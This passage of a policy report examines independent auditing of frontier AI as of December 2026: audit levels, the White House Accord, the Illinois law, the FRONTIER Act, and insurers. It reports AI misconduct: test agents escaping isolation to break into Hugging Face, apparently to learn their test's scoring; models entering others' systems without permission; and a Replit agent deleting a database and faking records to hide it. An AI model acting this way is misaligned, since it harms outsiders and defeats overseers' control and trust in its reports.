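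British factory boilers are the only case where the cause was known but there was no existing model to copy. Fairbairn founded an association about four years after proposing one. This might mean that knowing the cause is not enough to shorten the delay without a model to copy. It might equally mean that no single explosion in those years was bad enough to hurry him.

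## Independent checking of frontier AI by December 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that develop them. By early December 2026, several outside organisations were testing these models, one US state had passed a law requiring yearly audits, and six companies had promised the White House to hire auditors. No certification body yet met the three tests for a working body. How long the public has waited for one depends on which event counts as the first serious harm.

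### Choosing the first serious harm

Several families have sued chatbot companies over suicides. One of the earliest widely reported suits, filed in October 2024, concerns a 14-year-old in Florida who died that February after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Character.AI was known for companion characters rather than for the most capable general models, so this case is a doubtful starting point for frontier AI. The death of a 16-year-old in California in April 2025 is a closer match. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. In both cases the link is alleged, and it is hard to prove because a suicide rarely has a single cause.

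People who write rules for frontier AI also disagree about whether auditors should look for harms such as these deaths. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover emotional dependence on AI and help with self-harm, but their comparison of existing rules shows that the safety laws in California and New York cover neither. Several American laws and bills address "catastrophic risk", which in the Illinois version means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. AI may not yet have caused a disaster on that scale, in which case the wait for independent certification has not begun.

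The best-documented candidate is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reconstructed it for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, which are programs that work through a task on their own. It meant them to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers.

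The agents were taking a test inside OpenAI when they broke into another company's systems. The harm therefore reached an outsider, unlike an explosion confined to the inventor's workshop. It may not have been the first harm of this kind. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

| Starting event | Date | Time elapsed by 6 December 2026 |
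|---|---|---|
| Death in Florida, Character.AI lawsuit | February 2024 | 2 years 9 months |
| Death in California, OpenAI lawsuit | April 2025 | 1 year 8 months |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 148 days |
| One incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Possibly none yet | Possibly not started |

If the parents' allegation is true, April 2025 best fits the definition of first serious harm, because a customer died while using a frontier product in the ordinary way. An undisputed starting point would have to be the Hugging Face event, which makes the wait about a quarter as long.

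### Who checks now, and what they can see

METR could investigate the break-in because OpenAI invited it. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze this material because there was too much to read, and they warned that these agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

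OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. METR stated that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems or the company's plans for preventing a repeat, so METR could explain what the agents had done but not whether OpenAI had fixed the problem.

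Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about the pressure they felt. They wrote that knowing their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, although they stood by their conclusions. METR charges no fee, but it can't investigate a company that refuses to let it in. The Manchester boiler inspectors likewise could examine only the boilers of owners who had joined.

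The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, are two government bodies that test models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, both have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Most outside testers get only the access any customer has, but developers have let government institutes try deeper access, including to a model's written reasoning and to internal documents. Google, Microsoft and xAI have also agreed to give the US government early versions of their models for evaluations led by CAISI, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

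*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the White House met the leading companies in August 2026 about a new voluntary framework for government reviews of frontier models. The White House did not publish the framework. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" (Fortune, 2026). The executive order behind the framework states that it is not a licensing requirement, so developers are not formally required to get approval before releasing a model.

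Private certifiers also issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, a December 2023 standard for how a company manages AI risks. The think tank CEPA lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon's cloud business among the holders. The standard requires a company to assign responsibility for risks, assess them, record its decisions and respond when something goes wrong. In January 2026 Britain's accreditation service approved the British Standards Institution as the first certifier under its own scheme, so an outside body now checks at least one of these certifiers.

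An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate confirms that a company has a process for managing risk. As CEPA notes, it does not guarantee that ChatGPT's answers are accurate or that nobody can misuse Anthropic's Claude. These certificates are closer to the labour audits at Rana Plaza, which examined the company but not the building whose collapse killed people, than to the founding of a certification body for frontier AI. If they did count as its founding, the standard behind them would predate every event in the table above.

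### Four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, "does not yet exist". Their definition requires an outsider to verify a developer's safety claims and judge its practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. The checks they found at the end of 2025 mostly covered a single model at one point in time, under a confidential contract. Companies often changed their systems afterwards without letting the testers check them again.

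Staff of METR, UL Solutions and other organisations that could carry out such audits helped write the paper, so they have an interest in more auditing. Still, METR's investigation at OpenAI seven months later fits the paper's description, since it was a one-off on terms that the company largely set.

The four proposed AI Assurance Levels show how far a reader can trust an audit's conclusion. The proposal's dates are estimates from January 2026.

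| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What could still escape notice | Cost | Possible from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| 2, moderate | Months | Several systems, internal records, staff in several departments | Hidden systems and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
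| 3, high | Several years | Every model, decision and relevant employee | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus surprise inspections and tests of the computer hardware | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of tests found no sign that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but would take the company's word for much of the rest. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first audits at this level. At level 2, an auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that it followed its rules before a release. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term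 goal for the most advanced developers. They considered level 4 infeasible when they wrote, and the last two dates in the table assume large investments starting soon.

Their main warning is that an audit can be right about the product it examined and still mislead people about the company. A developer runs many models at once, including some that it never sells. In the Hugging Face break-in, for example, the agents ran on several models, including an internal OpenAI model. An auditor who tested only the models on sale would have missed it.

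Cost is unlikely to stop the largest developers from getting independent audits. A level 2 audit at $1 million would cost 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the Illinois law's $500 million revenue threshold.

### Promises to the White House

On 29 September 2026, 80 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checking. Each company should have controls that monitor its models, an internal team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

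The break-in probably influenced the text, which asks companies to make sure their models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. Mascellino notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently disclosed such incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems without permission.

The Accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put so much faith in self-policing. The text states that turning the steps into law may make sense later.

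The Accord set no dates. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported in mid-October that the administration's AI task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, said each company will also "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee by then.

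A company that meets each deadline on the last day will have its auditor a month before its standards. That may be harmless, since an auditor needs time to learn how a company works. A bigger gap is that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) pointed out on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The standards are also internal, so unless the companies agree on common ones, which they have promised to discuss, auditors could hold each of the six companies to different standards.

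### The Illinois audit law

Illinois has gone further than the Accord. On 6 July 2026, five days before the attack on Hugging Face, its governor signed the first US law that requires frontier developers to hire independent auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power. Each must have a yearly audit from 1 January 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has substantially complied with the law and explains every departure from it. The company then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state.

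The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the company must give the auditor all material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The higher figure is at most 0.6% of the yearly revenue of any company the law covers.

The standard is the weak part, because each developer writes its own plan for managing catastrophic risk. The law lists subjects the plan must cover, such as how the company decides that a model has become dangerous, but leaves much of the content to the company. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) describes the audits as confirming that companies comply with "their own standards". The American chemical industry's codes had a similar fault.

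New York's legislature had passed a similar audit requirement, but it was dropped after months of negotiations which, according to the NYU centre, industry heavily influenced. In Illinois the late start helps because few people yet know how to do these audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that it leaves about a year and a half to build the expertise.

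It is safer to treat 6 July 2026 as a provisional founding date for independent certification of frontier AI until somebody does the first audit, because the Illinois law creates no inspectors and requires no audit before 2028. The steamboat Act of 1838 is a precedent for using the date, since it counts as a founding even though it too left owners to find their own inspectors. With this date, the first-harm delay would be about 15 months from the death in California, and the law would have come before the Hugging Face break-in.

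### Licensed verifiers

Other proposals would have governments license private bodies, called independent verification organisations (IVOs), to check AI developers. Weil summarises these proposals and objects that developers would usually choose and pay their own IVO.

In spring 2026, Connecticut passed the first law allowing independent verification organisations (IVOs) to certify AI. Its consumer-protection department may approve up to five IVOs in a multi-year pilot. An IVO's certificate would help a company defend itself in a lawsuit but would not protect it completely. California's SB 813, which failed, would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

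The most ambitious plan is a federal bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has two kinds of outside check:

- A large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety plan. Large means more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years.
- A very large developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an IVO to judge whether the plan is good enough.

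An IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften the report first. It could examine unreleased models that a company uses internally, like the one in the Hugging Face attack. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified proved inadequately controlled, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had failed to act. A developer that broke the yearly audit rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million a day. BillTrack50 notes that the commerce secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

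The bill's safety test is vague. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Each IVO would propose its own methods for judging this, subject to government approval, and two IVOs could reasonably reach opposite verdicts on the same model. American wiring inspectors had the same problem in the 1880s.

The federal system would also take time. If the bill became law on 1 January 2027, officials would have until 30 June to write the licensing rules. Very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an IVO, so even if that licence were issued on 30 June, their deadline would be the end of June 2028. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party and shows that the bill has been pending in committee since the House referred it there on 23 July.

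### The European Union's rules

The European Union passed a binding AI law before any American state required audits, but it has postponed some of the law's most demanding duties, which apply to high-risk systems. CEPA gives the new dates as 2027 and 2028. In July 2026 Europe's standards bodies published the first standard meant to help companies comply. It covers how companies organise and document their quality controls. Once the European Commission recognises the standard, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the matching parts of the law.

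Those duties depend mainly on what a system is used for, such as screening job applicants, rather than how capable it is. Separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and a voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet them. Under the code, developers of the riskiest models should bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions. Brundage and colleagues judge that the code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence. This coverage is broader than that of the California and New York laws.

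### Which checkers pass the three tests

The table shows which of the three tests each checker passed by 6 December 2026.

| Checker | Written standard for the hazard | Most of the industry | Costly to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | No | Unclear | No |
| UK AISI | No | Unclear | No |
| US CAISI | Unclear, framework unpublished | Probably | Not by any formal rule |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers | No, company management only | About half of leading developers | No |
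| Accord auditors | Unclear, internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | Probably, once hired | No |
| Illinois auditors | In part, from 2028 | Probably, from 2028 | Yes, from 2028, with small fines |
| Connecticut's IVOs | Unclear | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act IVOs | Not law | Not law | Not law |

CAISI is probably the only body that passes any of the tests today. How much of the industry a body covers depends on which companies count as frontier developers. The Accord's six signatories do not include Microsoft, Amazon or the Chinese developers, so auditors hired under it would cover most of the leading American companies but a smaller share of the leading companies worldwide.

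Companies may still take a lack of certification or a bad report seriously because they care about their reputations. A large customer could also refuse to buy from a developer without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But no rule makes harm to reputation or lost sales likely enough for a developer to expect them. In this respect the checks resemble the early Manchester inspections, which also carried no predictable penalty.

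The Illinois auditors have the earliest fixed date for passing all three tests, if a developer's own plan counts as a written standard. The duty to hire them begins on 1 January 2028, so the first reports may not appear until later that year. The federal FRONTIER Act would override state audit laws, including this one, and require its own yearly audits within a year of becoming law. If it became law after the start of 2027, the first compulsory audit could be delayed.

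## Whether frontier AI has what shortened the delay elsewhere

As of December 2026, frontier AI clearly has two of the seven conditions that may have shortened the delay in other industries. There are few firms to check, and governments are threatening to step in. Four other conditions are partly present. The seventh, a gatekeeper that insists on outside checks, is not yet present.

| Condition | Present? | Main reason |
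|---|---|---|
| Known cause | Partly | Tests exist for some hazards but not for others |
| Ready model | Partly | Laws to copy, but no standard with pass marks for frontier developers |
| Loss-bearer | Partly | Insurers carry some AI losses but are starting to exclude them |
| Gatekeeper | No | Cloud companies and government buyers could act but have not |
| Few firms | Yes | Three companies hold over 80% of the business market |
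| Traceable harm | Partly | The evidence is often in the developer's own records |
| State threat | Yes | The Illinois audit law, the federal bill and lawsuits |

### What evaluators can measure

Engineers can describe how AI agents fail. Trout and colleagues list unreliable answers, pursuit of the wrong goal, security holes, and problems between interacting agents. For example, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database and then faked about 4,000 records to hide it. It is much harder to explain why a particular model did such a thing. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that researchers do not fully understand how these systems work and may never solve the problem perfectly.

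Evaluators do best where a computer or an expert can check the answer. METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the results. METR combined many test scores into one number and estimated that since October 2025 that number had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR concluded that growth in computing power did not explain the change, but the public report left out the evidence. Outside evaluators can therefore measure a developer's progress when they have access to its internal data and staff, but the public cannot check all of what they find.

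Open-ended work is harder to test. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on long, messy ones. Failures among many interacting agents are harder still to test for, and Trout and colleagues expect that at most fifty people worldwide study them full-time. The Hugging Face break-in, the best-documented AI incident, was a failure of this kind.

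### Laws to copy, and standards that miss the developers

A legislator who wanted to act after a disaster could copy the Illinois audit law or the FRONTIER Act. An auditor would have less to work with. Trout and colleagues compare four AI standards:

| Standard | Revised | Sets scores to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably every five years | No |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Every few years | No |
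| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | No |
| AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Every quarter | Yes |

ISO/IEC 42001, for example, does not mention the problem of AI agents making things up, while AIUC-1 calls for specific safeguards, such as showing users the source of a claim, and requires the agent to pass an outsider's tests. Trout and two co-authors work for the company that maintains AIUC-1, a conflict of interest they disclose.

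AIUC-1 is for businesses that deploy AI agents. It has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models, including the frontier developers.

### Insurers are backing away

Fire insurers responded to electric light in 1881 by writing wiring rules, whereas many American insurers are preparing not to cover AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording and is unrelated to the standards body ISO, introduced clauses that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. Rosanes (2026), in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, reports that by April five large insurers, including Chubb, Travelers and AIG, had filed to use these clauses or their own versions. A review of state filings found 2,369 exclusion records in force by mid-2026, though these are probably filings with regulators rather than customers'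 policies. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, reports that nobody may know how widely insurers use the clauses until customers renew their policies.

The insurers' worry is reasonable. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly adjusted AI camera on a production line, which could pass a whole defective batch and cause thousands of identical claims. Insurers also have few past losses from which to set a price. Lyons compares the AI exclusions to those for hacking losses about twenty years ago, which were followed by the growth of a large market in dedicated cyber insurance. AI insurance may develop the same way. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now explicitly cover AI. Separate AI policies also exist, but Trout and colleagues put the highest coverage limit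 at $50 million, a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest users will need.

As of March 2026, over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that did not mention AI. The insurers could not see this risk, so they had little reason to send an inspector.

Trout and colleagues also advise insurers, for now, to exclude losses caused by a fault in the underlying model, because one fault could hit thousands of customers at once. Following this advice protects insurers but leaves them with no financial stake in whether OpenAI or Anthropic is careful. By 1842, steamboat insurers had similarly backed away from covering boiler explosions.

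### Who could shut out an unchecked model

In Bangladesh a few dozen clothing brands bought from thousands of factories, whereas in AI many customers buy from a few companies. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have over 80% of the market for businesses that build on someone else's model. If all three refused a customer's demand for a certificate, the customer would have few other suppliers to choose from.

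Cloud companies could ask for a certificate before renting out the computers on which many models run. But Google both sells cloud computing and develops frontier models, so it would be judging its rivals.

Government buyers are a better prospect. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments recognise private standards when they buy AI. A similar attempt with computer security in the 1980s never reached most commercial software, but AI has far fewer suppliers. If governments bought the same models as everyone else, a purchasing rule covering three or four companies could protect most users.

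### Few firms, hidden evidence and a threat from the state

Ball argues that governments can oversee frontier AI without hiring many more staff because so few companies build it. These companies also share a reputation, and Trout and colleagues expect an AI accident like Three Mile Island to damage all of them. But they compete fiercely, unlike the regional power companies that founded INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body. Ball warns that developers who share safety information directly could break antitrust law. Oil companies had the same fear after *Deepwater Horizon*.

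Harm from AI is easy to trace when a chatbot gives a wrong answer in writing. But without detailed logs, investigators often cannot tell whether a loss came from the model or from the way a customer set it up. Part of the evidence may be on a web page that has since changed. METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI shared its records, whereas inspectors in 1937 could find bottles of the elixir without the company's help.

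Developers face a real threat from government, since Illinois has already passed its law and families are suing over deaths. But they may hope the September White House Accord will head off stricter rules, as the Manchester boiler association probably did.

The closest match among the earlier cases is American nuclear power in 1979. Like frontier AI, it had few firms, a government ready to act, no agreed test and no model to copy. The companies founded INPO within nine months, but it took about eight years to gain real influence. Frontier AI is in a weaker position even than nuclear power was, because a federal regulator could already close a nuclear plant, and no American agency has a comparable licensing power over frontier models.

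### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Under most current plans, a developer would choose and pay its own auditor, as the polluting plants did in Gujarat. Ball defends a voluntary version in which developers who join get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The best argument for this is that nobody yet knows how to check frontier AI well. Several bodies could try different methods at once, whereas a single regulator might commit everyone to a bad one.

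Weil replies that competition would reward leniency, as it did when banks shopped around for favourable credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Governments could withdraw a lenient verifier's licence, but Weil argues that they would need the same expertise they hire verifiers to provide. This slightly overstates the problem, because checking a sample of someone's work takes fewer experts than doing all of it. Repeat readings were one of the changes that made Gujarat's auditors more honest.

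Supporters also expect verifiers to protect their reputations. Langenbucher (2026) explains in *AI Gatekeepers* that this can fail when outsiders can't tell that an audit was bad, or when one client's fees matter more to the auditor than its reputation. Both are likely in frontier AI, where much of the evidence is secret and an auditor might have only two or three large clients.

Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay claims. An insurer would base the premium on a model's safety tests, the computing power used to train it and how customers use it. It could hire the same specialists as a private verifier and require fixes before renewing a policy. The insurer would have a reason to be strict because it would have to pay for the damage if it missed a danger.

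Weil says insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, in reply to critics who object that insurers have no history of AI disasters to price from. Trout and colleagues add that by the 1970s nuclear insurers were rating incidents with remarkable accuracy, helped by engineers and frequent visits to plants.

The size of a possible disaster is a harder problem. Weil puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion and accepts that no insurer could pay for an AI disaster on that scale. An insurer that would go bankrupt anyway has no more at stake than a paid auditor. Weil would therefore keep public oversight of extreme risks and might make all developers share the bill for a catastrophe. Weil also argues that precautions against small losses, such as containing agents during tests, help prevent large ones. This is convincing for a break-in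 like the one at Hugging Face, but less so for help with biological weapons, where an insurer might see no small losses before a huge one.

Insurance can also discourage openness. Trout and colleagues note that insurers and their clients sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers, and hide what they learn from an accident so that nobody can use it in court.

One argument for a public body is that inspectors on a fixed salary, like the steamboat inspectors after 1852, gain nothing by passing a dangerous product. A public body can also have a legal right to enter premises, and only a government can run classified tests of whether a model helps with weapons. Ball counters that a central regulator would probably adapt too slowly. Public agencies can also come to depend on the companies they oversee, as the FAA did with Boeing. But Britain and the United States already have government testers,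 so a public body could build on existing work.

Langenbucher proposes a compromise in which private auditors would need public accreditation and have to meet independence rules, as the EU's product certifiers do. They would disclose their methods and give each client a short certificate or score.

Who pays an auditor and who chooses it are separate decisions, which the dispute mixes up. Developers could pay into a common fund from which a public body assigned and paid private auditors, roughly as the researchers did in Gujarat. This would keep the private expertise that Ball wants and stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. It would not increase the number of qualified auditors, and somebody would still have to decide what counts as a pass.

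### Forecasts of AI progress and the length of the wait

In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

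| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher, as forecast | 2027 |
| Illinois audit duty begins | 1 January 2028 |
| Latest date for the largest developers to hire a verifier, if the FRONTIER Act passes on 1 January 2027 and the first licence comes by 30 June | End of June 2028 |
| Working body, if it takes the median eight years from the Illinois law | July 2034 |

If the forecast is right, a body would have to be working within about 13 months to be in time. Of the 19 bodies whose building time is at least partly known, only three were that quick: drug approval in 1938, the aviation agency of 1958 and California's leafy-greens programme. All three used experienced government staff.

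The forecast may well be wrong. It rests mainly on METR's estimate, and less than three months earlier a speed-up this large had a chance of under 4% even in the forecasters' most aggressive model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measured progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their earlier scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But a modest error would not change the comparison much. For a body working in July 2034 to come first, the actual wait would have to be almost seven times as long as the forecast wait, which runs to the end of 2027.

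Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organisations will determine how quickly it has effects. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption runs decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, certifiers have more time, because a hospital, for example, will not entrust its patients to a new model as soon as it is released.

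The disagreement is partly about what the tests measure. METR's combined score comes mostly from tasks with clear goals, and Kapoor and colleagues agree that AI has improved rapidly on those. But in their own first trials of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. If progress on tasks with clear goals carries over to research as a whole, the AI Futures Project's dates become much more plausible.

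Slow adoption of AI across the economy gives less protection against harm that starts inside a developer, as the Hugging Face attack did, so the wait for an outside checker still matters for that kind of harm.

### A disaster too large to learn from

Every disaster in the record left a society able to respond. Some experts cited by Trout and colleagues warn that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, which at worst could lead to human extinction. If the first AI disaster caused extinction, nobody would be left to found a certification body.

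One reply is that smaller incidents may come first. Weil points out that the Hugging Face break-in involved weakened safeguards and failed containment, which would also contribute to the worst scenarios. Another is that politicians would be among the victims. They could delay acting on boiler explosions that killed other people, but they might treat a threat to their own lives more like a possible war.

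Neither reply is very reassuring. In most of the earlier cases, years passed between the first serious harm and the disaster that prompted action, and politicians will act to save themselves only if they believe in the danger. A better answer is that some bodies formed without a trigger disaster. Fire insurers in Chicago and the founders of American aviation regulation acted because they expected to gain from safer products. The objection is therefore a good reason not to use trigger delays to plan for an extreme AI disaster, but it doesn't weaken the evidence on how long the bodies took to build, and it makes an early start more important.

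### Standards that go out of date

AI may change too fast for anyone to write a useful standard. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. If that continued for *m* months, the growth would be:

growth in task length = 2^(*m*/4)

Tasks would become about 1.7 times as long in three months, and about 33,000 times as long in the five years that ISO probably takes to revise a standard. The trend may not last that long, but a test written at the start of those five years would probably be useless well before the end.

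Ball suggests regulating the company instead of the model, because companies last longer than their models, which they update almost weekly. An auditor could check how a developer tests, contains and monitors whatever it is building. The insurance Weil proposes would also cover the developer as a whole for a year at a time, with a new assessment after a major change such as a large training run.

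Company-wide rules go out of date more slowly, but they can become too vague. Trout and colleagues warn that a standard that requires only "best practices" gives an auditor little guidance. The steamboat inspectors of 1838 also had little guidance. A workable standard would probably need lasting duties for the company and separate technical tests that experts could revise every few months. AIUC-1's quarterly updates indicate that a private body can update a standard this often, though so far only for businesses that use frontier models.
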